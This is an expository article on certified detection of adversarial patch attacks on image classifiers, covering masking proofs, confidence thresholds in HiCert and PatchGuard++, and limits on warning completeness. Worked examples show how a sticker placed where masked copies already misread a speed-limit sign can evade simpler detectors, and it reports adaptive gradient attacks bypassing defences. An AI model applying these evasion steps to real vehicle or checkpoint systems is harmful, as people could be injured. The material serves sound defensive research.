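# Certified coverage and complete warning in guarded machine-learning pipelines

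## How a guarded classifier sorts its inputs

A guarded classifier is a machine-learning classifier with a detector attached. The classifier gives each input a label from a fixed set, and another system, such as a car's speed control, acts on the label. The detector checks each input for signs of tampering. If it finds any, it raises a warning and the system ignores the label; otherwise the system uses the label. Researchers propose guarded classifiers for uses where acting on a wrong label could injure someone. Most of their work concerns images, and most of that concerns one kind of tampering, in which an attacker puts a sticker or painted patch in the scene.

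Detectors can miss attacks, and they can also warn on inputs that nobody has touched. For some inputs, researchers can prove that no patch within a stated limit will make the classifier err without also triggering a warning. They call these inputs certified.

### One traffic sign, two paths

Suppose a guarded classifier receives a photograph of a 50 km/h sign from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of road-sign photographs in 43 classes. The classifier returns the label "50 km/h" and a confidence, which is the model's score for that label on a scale from 0 to 1. The detector then runs its warning function on the same photograph, and the function either gives a warning or does not.

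If the warning function does not warn, the label goes to the downstream task, here the speed control, which uses it unchanged. If the function warns, the photograph goes to a fallback. *PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2023) suggests that a driving assistant could hand control to the human driver or carry out a cautious manoeuvre, and *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) mentions discarding the input.

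The system saves labour when it returns a label without a warning, which is also the outcome an attacker wants. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checkpoint that uses image classifiers to recognise faces and objects. If labels without warnings are reliable enough, the guards can spend much less time checking the people and bags that received them. The system fails if it labels a wanted man with a sticker on his face as a lawful citizen and gives no warning.

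Some defences go further than detecting a patch and try to recover the label the classifier would have given without it. Huang and colleagues doubt that this is always possible, since a patch may hide the only part of the image that determines the label. If a sticker covers the first digit of a speed limit, for example, the rest of the image doesn't show what that digit was. They argue that in such cases a warning is more sensible than a guess.

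### What the attacker may do

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image whose pixels the attacker may set freely. Write x for the benign image, meaning the one that no attacker has altered. Let P be a grid of the same size with 1s inside the patch and 0s everywhere else, and let z be any image the attacker likes. The patched image is

x′ = (1 − P) ⊙ x + P ⊙ z,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term keeps the original picture outside the patch, and the second fills the patch with the attacker's content. The patched image is harmful if the classifier labels it wrongly. A sticker that leaves the sign reading "50 km/h" is litter, and the detector has no duty to report it.

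The limits on P are the only restrictions on the attack. Usually P is one square of at most a given size, in any position. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) allows a square of up to 2.4% of the pixels anywhere on the sign. Zhou and colleagues use a square of 32 by 32 pixels on images of 224 by 224 in their main experiments, about 2% of the pixels, while Huang and colleagues go up to a quarter of the image. The square may lie on the object itself. The defender has to fix the maximum size beforehand, and a guarantee for 2% patches does not apply to a sticker that covers 5%.

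A patch can have any colour or contrast, whereas the older and better-known attack flips the label by changing every pixel too slightly for a person to notice. According to Huang and colleagues, that attack is hard to stage outside a computer because cameras miss small differences, physical noise washes them out, printers reproduce them badly, and nobody can repaint the whole background of a street. A sticker has none of these problems. Huang and colleagues also point out that a guarantee against the worst patch of a given size covers accidents of that size, such as a blurred spot on the lens, because the patch may contain anything.

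### Testing against known attacks

In empirical detection, developers collect patches from known attacks, adjust the detector until it catches them, and report the fraction caught. That fraction applies only to the collected attacks, and an attacker can use a different one.

An attacker with full knowledge of the defence can design a more effective attack, called an adaptive attack. If the detector is a neural network, the attacker can often compute its gradients, which show how to change each pixel to lower the chance of a warning, and then search for a patch that fools the classifier and the detector together. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks substantially bypassed existing defences for object detectors, the models that locate and name things in a scene. The results were uneven, as the attacks easily bypassed a defence called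 SAC but not one called PAD. The paper attributes PAD's resistance to its large and complex segmentation model, through which the attacker's gradients are hard to optimise. This is a reasonable explanation for why those attacks failed, but a much weaker reason to expect the next one to fail, since somebody may find a better way to optimise.

More testing does not close the gap, because a 32 × 32 pixel square fits into a 224 × 224 pixel image in 193 × 193 = 37,249 positions, and in each position its 1,024 pixels can take more colour combinations than any laboratory could try.

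In certified detection, the researcher sets limits on the patch and then proves, for a given benign image, that every harmful version within those limits triggers a warning. Nearly all the methods make copies of the image with a different region blanked out in each, so that at least one copy contains no part of the patch and the attacker cannot influence it. The guarantee for a certified image holds against any attack within the limits, even if the detector's design is public.

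The proof works for only some images. A failed proof doesn't mean that a successful attack exists, because the analysis assumes the worst about what a patch can do to the classifier. But it is a bad sign. When Zhou and colleagues attacked a simple blanking-out detector with 32-pixel patches, they succeeded on almost all the uncertified images from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, and on more than a quarter of the uncertified traffic signs.

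### Two checks at two times

Unlike the warning function, the proof needs the correct label, because checking whether a sign has harmful versions that escape the warning requires knowing what the sign shows. Developers therefore run a separate certification function before deployment, on benign test images that people have already labelled.

On the road there is no such label, and the photograph may not be benign, because it may already have a patch on it. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) raises the same difficulty for defences that try to recover the right label. According to the paper, most of these defences offer their guarantees before deployment and for benign samples, whereas a live input may or may not carry a patch.

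The car runs only the warning function, and neither the car nor its maker can check whether the sign ahead is a certified one. The maker knows only the share of test images that passed certification. Huang and colleagues therefore describe the guarantee as statistical, meaning that it holds for a distribution of inputs and not for any particular live input. It carries over to the road to the extent that the signs there resemble those in the test set.

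### Three questions about one image

For each benign test image, a developer can ask whether the classifier labels it correctly, whether it triggers a warning, and whether it is certified. These are separate questions. Certification does not guarantee both a correct label and no warning, as a case from Zhou and colleagues shows.

The classifier correctly reads the 50 km/h sign in an example from Zhou and colleagues. When the detector blanks out parts of the photograph, the classifier still reads many of the masked copies as 50, but it reads the rest as 100. A simple detector that warns on any disagreement will therefore raise a false alarm on this clean sign. It cannot certify the sign, however, because a well-placed patch can make the classifier read every copy as 100, which removes the disagreement. Their patched version of the sign does this, and the simple detector gives no warning.

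HiCert, the detector that Zhou and colleagues propose, also warns when the classifier gives a masked copy the expected label with low confidence. Suppose that all the stray readings of 100 on the clean photograph had low confidence. Then every harmful version of the sign would trigger a warning for one reason or the other, so the sign would be certified. The detector would still warn on the clean photograph because some of its masked copies disagree, even though the photograph is certified and the classifier labels it correctly.

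The warning concerns the photograph in hand, while the certificate concerns all the harmful photographs that an attacker could make from it, so the two do not contradict each other.

Such images are common. The table gives the shares that Zhou and colleagues found for HiCert on ImageNet with patches of about 2%. Confidence below the threshold of 0.8 counts as low. The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

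| Label correct? | Warning? | Certified? | Share of benign test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | 42.4% |
| yes | yes | yes | 39.6% |
| yes | yes | no | 0.5% |
| yes | no | no | 0.0% |
| no | yes | yes | 11.9% |
| no | yes | no | 4.6% |
| no | no | no | 1.1% |
| no | no | yes | 0.0% |

About four in ten images are in the same position as the certified speed-limit sign. Another 11.9% are images that the classifier gets wrong but HiCert still certifies, because the certificate covers the warnings and not the correctness of the label.

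The answers also depend on the detector as much as on the image. Zhou and colleagues ran an older detector, PatchGuard++, with the same classifier and threshold. PatchGuard++ warns only when a masked copy disagrees with high confidence, and it treats the same 39.6% of images in the opposite way, giving neither a warning nor a certificate. On those images, it would bother users far less but would also be easier to attack.

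A benign image cannot be certified and misclassified without triggering a warning, so that combination in the table is always empty. An attacker may choose to change nothing, so a misclassified benign image counts as one of its own harmful versions. If the image is certified, every harmful version triggers a warning, including the image itself.

Without the certificate, an attacker may be able to suppress the warning on a misclassified image. Zhou and colleagues describe a cliff sign that the classifier mistakes for a no-limit sign. The detector warns, so the mistake does no harm. An attacker can then add a patch that only suppresses the warning, and the misclassification reaches the car.

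The remaining 6.2% of images in the table have no certificate. If a detector could certify every benign image, no harmful version of any of them would pass without a warning. This property is called warning completeness. Zhou and colleagues observe that a safety-critical system could then act on any label that arrived without a warning, with no safety concerns. This is clearly desirable for a car or a checkpoint, so why not require the detector to catch every harmful input?

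## What certified detection guarantees, and how it is proved

Whether a detector could catch every harmful input depends on how researchers prove that it catches every harmful version of a single image. The basic proof has four steps, and what it establishes depends on which of two definitions of a certified image researchers use.

Write f for the classifier, w for the warning function and v for the certification function. Let x be a benign image with true label y₀, and let A(x) be the set of all images that an attacker can make by putting one allowed patch on x, including x itself. For HiCert, Zhou and colleagues define certified detection as follows:

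v(x) = True only if, for every x′ in A(x), f(x′) ≠ y₀ implies w(x′) = True.

The definition does not limit warnings about patched images that are still labelled correctly, so an attacker who cannot get a wrong label past the detector can still trigger warnings at will. *PatchCleanser* (2021), which proposes a defence that recovers the true label, calls detection the weaker guarantee because an attacker can force a detector to withhold its answer every time.

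The definition also does not specify whether the detector should warn about x itself. According to Zhou and colleagues, two older detectors, ScaleCert and PatchGuard++, required that a certified image draw no warning. By that standard, the 50 km/h sign that HiCert certifies and still warns about would not count as certified.

### The rival definition

Other researchers compare the label of the patched image with the label of the benign image, and not with the truth. Zhou and colleagues themselves did so in *CrossCert*, a year before HiCert. There a detector certifies x if, for every x′ in A(x),

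f(x′) ≠ f(x) implies w(x′) = True.

Huang and colleagues prove the same property for PatchCensor, and Li, Zhang and Xie prove it in *ViP*. If the classifier labels the benign image correctly, f(x) = y₀ and the two definitions coincide. Zhou and colleagues assume f(x) = y₀ in *MRCert* because their theory concerns robustness, not correctness.

The definitions differ when an image is misclassified. The table lists what each one requires of a detector that has certified a cliff sign.

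| Label of the benign photograph | Label of the patched photograph | Warning required by HiCert's definition? | Warning required by the rival definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cliff | cliff | no | no |
| cliff | no limit | yes | yes |
| no limit | no limit | yes | no |
| no limit | cliff | no | yes |

In the third row, the car receives "no limit" at a cliff, yet the rival definition requires no warning because the label has not changed. Conversely, in the last row, the detector must warn about a patch even though it happens to correct the label.

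Li and colleagues call an attack that draws no warning "harmless" because they prove that it did not change the prediction. That word is accurate only if the original prediction was correct. Zhou and colleagues object that requiring only an unchanged prediction underestimates the attacker, who may know the true label and accept any wrong one, including the one the classifier already gives.

Huang and colleagues concede that the classifier may be wrong even on the parts of the image that the attacker cannot touch, but they attribute such errors to the classifier's limited ability, not to the attack. This is correct for the images that PatchCensor certifies, because it certifies an image only if the classifier gives the image and all its masked copies the same label. If that label is wrong, the benign photograph already passes without a warning, so the attacker gains nothing by adding a patch.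 However, the downstream system still receives a wrong label, and Huang and colleagues account for this by counting only correctly classified images in their certified accuracy.

The rival definition has the practical advantage of not requiring the true label. PatchCensor can therefore run the same check on test images and live inputs. But a car must not act on a wrong label, whether or not an attacker changed it, so HiCert's definition is the one that matters for warning completeness. From here on, "certified" has HiCert's meaning unless otherwise noted.

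### Masked copies

A mask M is a grid of the same size as the image, with 1s in the region to blank out and 0s elsewhere. The masked copy of x is

x_M = (1 − M) ⊙ x.

A mask covers a patch if every pixel of the patch lies under the mask, or P ⊙ M = P. Now apply such a mask to the patched image x′ = (1 − P) ⊙ x + P ⊙ z:

x′_M = (1 − M) ⊙ (1 − P) ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ P ⊙ z.

The second term is zero, because 1 − M is 0 wherever P is 1. In the first term, the factor (1 − P) makes no difference, because every pixel outside the mask is also outside the patch. What remains is

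x′_M = (1 − M) ⊙ x = x_M.

The masked copy of the patched image is thus pixel-for-pixel identical to the masked copy of the benign image. The classifier is a fixed function, so it gives both copies the same label with the same confidence. Every proof in this section depends on that equality.

The defender does not know where the patch is, so it uses a covering mask set, which contains, for every allowed patch, at least one mask that covers it. The detector makes one masked copy of the input per mask, so at least one copy is free of the patch. The detector does not identify that copy, and the proof does not require it to.

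A covering set can be much smaller than the number of patch positions. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels has 193 possible positions along each side of a 224-pixel image. A mask 64 pixels wide covers 33 neighbouring positions, so six masks per side are enough, or 36 in all. Zhou and colleagues use 36 masks in their main experiments. Wider masks would reduce the number further and save computing time, but each would hide more of the image, making the classifier more likely to misclassify what is left.

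Huang and colleagues build their masks from the tiles of a vision transformer, a neural network that cuts an image into square tiles and relates them to one another. In their illustration, an image of 30 by 30 pixels has nine tiles of 10 by 10. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels can touch at most four tiles, when it lies across a corner where they meet. A mask of two by two tiles is therefore large enough to cover the patch, and it fits into the image in four positions. PatchCensor stops the network from using the hidden tiles instead of painting over them, but the effect on the proof is the same.

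The guarantee does not depend on how the detector hides the patch. Li and colleagues state the general requirement that, for every image and every allowed attack, at least one classifier in a given set must return the same label before and after the attack. One classifier applied to the copies from a covering mask set meets this requirement. So does a scheme against two patches at once, provided some copy hides both.

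### One-mask agreement

The simplest detector built on masked copies warns if they disagree with the whole image. Zhou and colleagues call its condition one-masking agreement. For an input x̂, which may or may not carry a patch, the rules are:

- **Warning:** w(x̂) = True if f(x̂_M) ≠ f(x̂) for at least one mask M in the covering set.
- **Certification:** v(x) = True if f(x_M) = y₀ for every mask M in the covering set.

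An image that meets the certification rule is consistent. The proof that the rule is sound starts with a consistent image x and any harmful version x′ of it.

1. The patch in x′ lies wholly under some mask M, because the mask set is a covering one.
2. Blanking out that region removes the patch, so x′_M = x_M.
3. The classifier gives x_M the true label, because x is consistent. It therefore gives x′_M the true label as well: f(x′_M) = y₀.
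4. The classifier gives the whole image x′ a wrong label, because x′ is harmful. Hence f(x′_M) ≠ f(x′), and the detector warns.

The argument doesn't use f(x), so it also holds when the classifier gets an image wrong but all of its masked copies right. This is very rare. Zhou and colleagues found only one such image among the 8,751 ImageNet images that their classifier mislabelled.

The proof for PatchCensor has the same steps, with f(x) in place of y₀. Suppose that the classifier gives x and all its masked copies the label f(x), and that a patched version x′ triggers no warning. The masked copy of x′ that hides the patch still has the label f(x). Because there is no warning, all the labels agree, so x′ also has that label. This proves only that f(x′) = f(x), which is the rival definition.

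### Nine copies of a speed-limit sign

The photograph of the 50 km/h sign is 224 by 224 pixels, and the patch is 32 by 32. Nine masks are enough to cover the patch wherever it is, if each mask is 96 pixels wide and they start at pixels 0, 64 and 128 in both directions. The masked copies are numbered 1 to 9, row by row from the top left, so the mask in copy 5 hides the centre. The readings and confidences in this example are invented.

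Suppose first that the classifier reads the photograph and all nine copies as 50, so the agreement rule certifies the image. An attacker then puts a sticker in the centre, where only mask 5 covers it, and the classifier now reads the whole photograph as 100. The other eight copies show the sticker, and in the worst case the classifier reads them all as 100 too. But copy 5 looks the same as it did before the attack, so the classifier still reads it as 50. This one disagreement is enough for the detector to warn.

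Now suppose that the classifier reads copies 4 and 5 of the clean photograph as 100, because their masks hide much of the digit 5. The image is no longer consistent and gets no certificate. The attacker places a sticker 64 pixels from the left edge and 96 from the top, where both of these masks cover it and no other mask hides any part of it. The classifier still reads copies 4 and 5 as 100, because their masks hide the sticker. The attacker therefore only needs a design that makes the classifier read the whole photograph and the other seven copies as 100. If the attacker finds one, all nine copies agree with the whole photograph, and the car receives "100 km/h" without a warning.

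Even here, the attacker's choices are limited. The false label has to be 100, since a sticker that made the sign read 80 would leave copies 4 and 5 in disagreement. If the sticker were in a place that only mask 9 covers, copy 9 would still correctly read 50, and the detector would warn. Zhou and colleagues prove in a separate theorem that if a mask covers the patch and the classifier labels that masked copy correctly, any harmful patch in that place causes a disagreement. So an uncertified image still has regions where an attack cannot go unnoticed.

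The certification rule is based on the worst case, in which a sticker in the weak position changes the predictions on all seven copies at once. The sign therefore gets no certificate, even though such a sticker may not exist.

No rule that only compares labels can catch this attack without also warning about clean signs whose labels all agree. After the attack, the photograph and the nine copies are all read as 100, and a clean 100 km/h sign can produce the same readings. To tell the two cases apart, the detector needs more information about the copies.

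### Earlier detectors

McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Reports Defense*, were the first to detect patches with a guarantee in this way. They moved a blank square across the image pixel by pixel and ran the classifier at each position. In the simplest version, they raised an alarm if the classifier gave one label at all nine positions in some three-by-three block and a different label at all nine positions in another. This took so many runs of the classifier that they tested it only on images of at most 32 by 32 pixels.

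ScaleCert (2021) reduced computation by passing on only the most important neurons in the network's early layers. Zhou and colleagues class its guarantee as weaker because it is not deterministic.

PatchCensor applied masking to vision transformers, which tolerate missing tiles well. This made masking practical on large photographs without special training. ViP instead used a masked autoencoder, a transformer trained on pictures with parts missing, and extended the guarantee to two patches.

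None of these detectors can certify an image under HiCert's definition unless the image is consistent, so they give no guarantee for the sign with two stray readings.

### Ignoring uncertain copies: PatchGuard++

*PatchGuard++* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021), a detector from the same period, does use one further piece of information, the classifier's confidence. Xiang and Mittal wanted a method that was fast enough for large images and did not disturb users too often. For speed, they used a network in which each internal feature depends on only a small window of the image. A patch can then corrupt only a limited number of features, and the detector can compute the features once and mask them instead of the pixels.

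To reduce false alarms, they let uncertain copies abstain. Write c(x̂_M) for the classifier's confidence in its label for a masked copy, and τ for the confidence threshold. PatchGuard++ follows these rules:

- **Warning:** w(x̂) = True if, for at least one mask M, f(x̂_M) ≠ f(x̂) and c(x̂_M) > τ.
- **Certification:** v(x) = True if, for every mask M, f(x_M) = y₀ and c(x_M) > τ.

The proof also uses the fact that the copy without the patch keeps its confidence as well as its label. If x is certified, that confidence is above τ, so the copy's disagreement with the harmful image counts. With τ = 0, no copy abstains and the rules reduce to one-mask agreement.

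We return to the sign with two stray readings and suppose that the classifier reads copies 4 and 5 as 100, with confidences of 0.60 and 0.70, and the other seven as 50, each with confidence 0.95. We set τ to 0.8. On the clean photograph, PatchGuard++ ignores the two uncertain copies and gives no warning, as Xiang and Mittal intended, whereas the agreement rule would raise a false alarm. But the sign remains uncertified, and the attack described above still works. The attack even becomes easier, because the attacker no longer has to make the classifier read all seven other copies as 100. A copy that the classifier still reads as 50 does not stop the attack if its confidence in that reading falls to 0.8 or below.

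PatchGuard++ also fails to certify some images whose masked copies all get the same label. If the classifier labels all nine copies 50 but its confidence on copy 9 is only 0.70, below the detector's threshold, an attacker can put the sticker under mask 9. Copy 9 still disagrees with the false label, but the detector ignores that low-confidence prediction. Raising the threshold therefore reduces both warnings and certificates.

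### Warning about uncertain copies: HiCert

Where PatchGuard++ ignores an uncertain copy, HiCert warns. Its rules, in an equivalent but slightly shorter form than the one Zhou and colleagues give, are:

- **Warning:** w(x̂) = True if, for at least one mask M, f(x̂_M) ≠ f(x̂) or c(x̂_M) < τ.
- **Certification:** v(x) = True if, for every mask M, f(x_M) = y₀ or c(x_M) < τ.

HiCert issues no warning only if the classifier gives every masked copy the same label as the whole image, each with a confidence of at least τ. It certifies a benign image if every masked copy that the classifier gets wrong has a confidence below τ; copies it gets right may have any confidence. This rule doesn't depend on the classifier's label for the whole image, so HiCert can certify images that the classifier gets wrong.

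The theorem is that if v(x) = True, then HiCert warns about every harmful version x′ of x. To prove it, let M be a mask that covers the patch in x′. Then x′_M = x_M, so this masked copy has the same label and confidence as before the attack. There are two cases.

If the classifier gives x_M the true label, it also gives x′_M the true label. Since x′ is harmful, the classifier gives x′ a wrong label, so the labels of x′ and x′_M differ and HiCert warns.

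**If the classifier gives x_M a wrong label**, its confidence on this copy is below τ because x is certified, and it stays below τ after the attack. If the copy's label differs from that of the whole image, HiCert warns because of the disagreement. If the two labels match, HiCert warns because of the low confidence.

These cases cover everything an attacker can do with one allowed patch. The attacker can remove the disagreement by making the false label match the stray reading, but the copy's confidence stays low because the attacker cannot affect a copy that does not show the patch.

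On the speed-limit sign, the stray readings of 100 have confidences of 0.60 and 0.70, both below 0.8, so HiCert certifies the photograph. Suppose the attacker repeats the attack that defeated the agreement rule, placing the sticker where masks 4 and 5 both cover it. The classifier then reads the whole photograph and the other seven copies as 100, with a confidence of 0.99 if the sticker is very effective. It also reads copies 4 and 5 as 100, but their confidences are still 0.60 and 0.70 because the masks hide the sticker, so HiCert warns.

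If the confidence for copy 5 were 0.85, there would be no certificate. The attacker could move the sticker to the centre, where only mask 5 covers it, and copy 5 would then agree with the false label at a confidence above the threshold. To avoid a warning from HiCert, the attacker would also have to raise the other eight copies' confidence to 0.8. That is harder than getting past the agreement rule, but the proof cannot rule it out.

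The next table compares the detectors on four versions of the clean photograph, with τ = 0.8. In each version, the classifier correctly classifies the whole photograph as 50. It also classifies any copy that the table does not mention as 50, with a confidence of 0.95.

| Masked copies of the clean sign | One-mask agreement | PatchGuard++ | HiCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| all nine read as 50 with 0.95 | silent, certified | silent, certified | silent, certified |
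| copy 9 read as 50 with 0.70 | silent, certified | silent, not certified | warns, certified |
| copies 4 and 5 read as 100 with 0.60 and 0.70 | warns, not certified | silent, not certified | warns, certified |
| copies 4 and 5 read as 100 with 0.60 and 0.85 | warns, not certified | warns, not certified | warns, not certified |

For the sign with the stray readings below the threshold, HiCert adds a certificate without adding a false alarm, because the agreement rule already warns about the clean photograph. For the sign with one uncertain but correct copy, which the agreement rule already certifies without a warning, HiCert adds only a false alarm. This false alarm is unavoidable because the warning function has no access to the true label, so it cannot distinguish a correct low-confidence reading of a clean sign from a stray one that an attacker has exploited.

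HiCert needs no more runs of the classifier than the agreement rule, since the classifier produces a confidence along with each label.

### Why low confidence is the right signal

The proof uses only the fact that the attacker cannot alter the copy that lacks the patch. It does not depend on any link between low confidence and error, and it would work with any other property of that copy. Zhou and colleagues tested a reversed HiCert that certifies an image if all its wrongly read copies have confidence above a threshold. This version needed a very low threshold to certify most of the inconsistent images. But a reversed detector must also warn when an agreeing copy has confidence above the threshold, so with a very low threshold it would warn on nearly every clean image.

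The original version is useful because classifiers tend to have only moderate confidence when blanking out a region makes them misclassify a benign image, while their correct classifications of consistent images mostly have high confidence. Zhou and colleagues observed this pattern in 5,000 ImageNet photographs. With a threshold between the two groups, HiCert can certify many inconsistent images and still leave many clean ones without a warning. If a classifier made its mistakes at a confidence of 0.99, the theorem would still hold, but HiCert would certify few images beyond the consistent ones at any threshold below 0.99.

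### The two ends of the threshold

At τ = 0, no copy's confidence is below the threshold, so HiCert warns only about disagreements and certifies only consistent images. It is therefore the same detector as one-mask agreement.

Raising τ in HiCert can only add certificates, because a wrongly read copy that was below the old threshold is also below the new one. The sign with a stray reading at 0.85 fails at τ = 0.8 but passes at τ = 0.9. For the same reason, raising τ can only add warnings. At 0.9, HiCert also warns about every clean image that has a correctly read copy with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9. In PatchGuard++, raising the threshold can only remove certificates and warnings.

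Zhou and colleagues define confidence as a number strictly between 0 and 1, so at τ = 1 every masked copy of every image has confidence below the threshold. A misclassified copy can then no longer block a certificate, and HiCert certifies all benign images, including those the classifier gets wrong. It also finds a low-confidence copy of every input, patched or clean, so it always warns, just as the trivial detector does.

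## Why complete warning is out of reach in practice

At τ = 1, HiCert catches every harmful input but lets no label through. HiCert may just be crude, and a better detector could catch every harmful input while raising no warning on most clean ones. Arguments about whether such a detector is possible are easy to misread because Zhou and colleagues use "complete" for two different properties.

### Two senses of completeness

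Warning completeness is a property of the warning function: no harmful version of any benign image passes in silence.

Certification completeness requires the certification function v to return True for every benign image x whose harmful versions all trigger warnings. Soundness requires v(x) = True only for such images. Zhou and colleagues describe HiCert as sound but incomplete in this sense.

HiCert is incomplete because its certification function assumes a worst-case attacker. It does not certify the 50 km/h sign with a stray reading at 0.85, and it does not check whether any sticker could exploit that reading. As Zhou and colleagues point out, an attacker may be unable to change the label of some other copy. In that case, the sign is protected but has no certificate.

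An exact certification function exists in principle. Pixels have finitely many values, so a developer could try every patch in every position and check whether any gets past the detector. But with 256 levels for each of three colours, a patch of 32 by 32 pixels has 256^3,072 possible fillings, a number with about 7,400 digits. Tramèr notes in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) that exhaustive search could likewise certify any robust classifier if time did not matter.

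More computing or a sharper analysis could add certificates without changing any warnings, but neither can make an incomplete set of warnings complete. If a harmful version of the sign triggers no warning, further analysis can only confirm that the warning is missing.

Testing gives at best a rough estimate of how many protected images go uncertified. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 images from each dataset, with 80 random starts per image and 150 steps per start, and some of the uncertified traffic signs withstood the attack. Those signs may be protected, but the attack used only the classifier's gradients and no knowledge of the detector, so a stronger attack might have succeeded on some of them.

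The terms also vary between fields. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) models a defence as a protocol between two parties. In this model, completeness means the defence raises no alarm on ordinary inputs, and soundness means attacks either fail or set off an alarm.

### The trivial detector

The trivial detector has w(x̂) = True for every input x̂, so it warns on every harmful input and is warning-complete. It also protects every benign image, so a certification function that always returns True is sound and complete for it. However, no label ever reaches the downstream task.

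Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, acknowledge that a detector that always warns satisfies their definition of a certified detector. They exclude it by reporting the false alarm rate, which is 100% for such a detector, alongside the rate of detected attacks. Tramèr excludes it in the definition itself by counting a warning about a clean input as an error.

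An ideal detector would warn exactly when the classifier's label is wrong. It too would be complete in both senses, and it would give no false alarms. Every warning-complete detector must give all the warnings that the ideal one gives, and the question is how many false alarms it must also give.

### Detectors that see only labels

Zhou and colleagues argue that a detector based on label disagreement cannot become complete unless it warns about everything. Spelled out, their argument has three premises:

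1. The warning depends only on whether all the masked copies get the same label as the whole image.
2. Some harmful images show full agreement.
3. Some harmful images show a disagreement.

Under the first premise, only four warning functions are possible: one never warns, one warns only on disagreement, one warns only on agreement, and one always warns. Some harmful images show agreement and others show disagreement, so a complete detector has to warn in both cases, and only the function that always warns does so.

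The last two premises are hard to dispute. The attacks on uncertified ImageNet photographs produced harmful images with full agreement, and every harmful version of a consistent image shows a disagreement.

The first premise is stricter than necessary, since a detector could look at the labels themselves. It would still have to treat the successfully attacked 50 km/h sign like a clean 100 km/h sign, because their labels are the same. A complete detector must therefore warn about every clean sign whose labels an attacker can reproduce, but it need not warn about combinations of labels that no attack can produce. This is slightly better than warning about everything, but it helps little if attackers can imitate most classes.

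HiCert avoids the argument by also using the classifier's confidence, but a weaker form of the difficulty remains. If a harmful image has copies that all agree with a confidence of at least τ, HiCert cannot distinguish it from a clean image about which it does not warn. Any detector bases its decision on signals computed from the image, so if a harmful image and a clean one produce the same signals, it must warn about both or neither. Richer signals make such coincidences rarer, but even a detector that uses the entire image cannot distinguish a harmful image from an identical clean one.

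### Two photographs one patch apart

The same image can be clean in one history and harmful in another. The argument below follows from the definition of certified detection, and neither Zhou and colleagues nor Tramèr presents it.

Let a be a photograph of a combination lock and b a photograph of a padlock. Suppose that:

1. Both are benign inputs, so a camera could deliver either without any attacker.
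2. They are identical except inside one region that an allowed patch can fill, so b is in A(a) and a is in A(b).
3. Their true labels differ.
4. The classifier labels both correctly.

The classifier labels b "padlock". If b is a patched version of a, whose true label is "combination lock", then b is a harmful input, and the definition requires a warning about b if the detector certifies a. But b may instead be an unaltered photograph of a padlock, in which case the label is correct and the warning is a false alarm. The same reasoning applies with a and b swapped. The table shows what each choice of warnings allows.

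| Warning about clean lock a? | Warning about clean padlock b? | Can a be certified? | Can b be certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no |
| no | yes | possibly | no |
| yes | no | no | possibly |
| yes | yes | possibly | possibly |

The fourth premise is unnecessary if the detector is warning-complete. If the classifier labels b correctly, b is a harmful version of a. If it labels b wrongly, b counts as a harmful version of itself. The detector has to warn about b in either case, and about a for the same reason, and no change to the classifier can prevent this. The ideal detector also cannot exist for such a pair, because whether "padlock" is the wrong label for b depends on where b came from.

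A real photograph from Zhou and colleagues illustrates this in HiCert. The classifier correctly recognises a combination lock, but when a mask hides the dial, it labels the masked copy "padlock" with a confidence of 0.95. HiCert can certify the photograph only if τ is above 0.95. A padlock photograph that matched this one everywhere outside the dial would produce the same masked copy under the same mask, with the same label and confidence. If τ is high enough to certify the combination lock, HiCert would therefore also warn about the clean padlock, because the confidence of its masked copy is below τ.

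Speed-limit signs are a more worrying example, because a 50 and an 80 may differ only in the first digit. When the sign fills a photograph 224 pixels wide, the digit is probably too large for a patch of 32 by 32, but it would fit if the patch were larger or the sign further away. A developer could then choose to warn about the clean 80 but not the clean 50. This could protect the 50 sign, because any sticker that turned it into the 80 would cause a warning. A sticker that turned the 80 sign into the 50 would cause no warning, and the car would drive too slowly. For a speed limit, this may be the better error to accept, though every such clean 80 would still cause a false alarm.

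The argument requires only that the camera could have produced either photograph, not that a test set contains both. Sensor noise alone would make any two real photographs differ, but if the noise and the background do not depend on the digit, then for every possible photograph of a 50 sign there is a possible photograph of an 80 sign with the same pixels everywhere outside the digit.

Complete warning is easy to achieve on a set of collected photographs. Suppose a developer stores a finite test set in which no two images of different classes are one patch apart. A detector that stays silent only when the input exactly matches a stored image and the classifier labels that image correctly is warning-complete for this set and raises no false alarms on it. On the road, it would warn about everything, because no live photograph would match a stored one. The difficulty is in getting the detector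 to stay silent on new photographs without also staying silent on attacks.

Let q be the share of benign inputs that are one allowed patch away from a possible benign input of another class. The argument also shows that any warning-complete detector must warn about at least this share of benign inputs, so the detector is almost trivial if q is close to 1. If q is small, the argument does not rule out a useful complete detector.

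In 2021, Raghuram and colleagues claimed that their detector missed at most 5% of attacks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with at most 20% false alarms. Tramèr also points out that the changes they allowed to the whole image were larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could therefore replace an image of one digit with a genuine image of another and reduce the detector's accuracy to chance.

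### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr proves a more general limit by showing that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier. His theorem applies to attacks whose size is measured as a distance between images, such as the largest change to any pixel value. He calls a guarded classifier robust on an image x at distance ε if it gives x the true label y without a warning and gives every image within distance ε of x either the label y or a warning.

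From any such guarded classifier, Tramèr constructs an ordinary classifier that always returns a label. On an input x̂, which may have been altered, it works as follows:

1. Run the guarded classifier on x̂. If there is no warning, return its label.
2. If there is a warning, search all the images within distance ε/2 of x̂ for one that triggers no warning, and return the label of that image. If there is none, return a random label.

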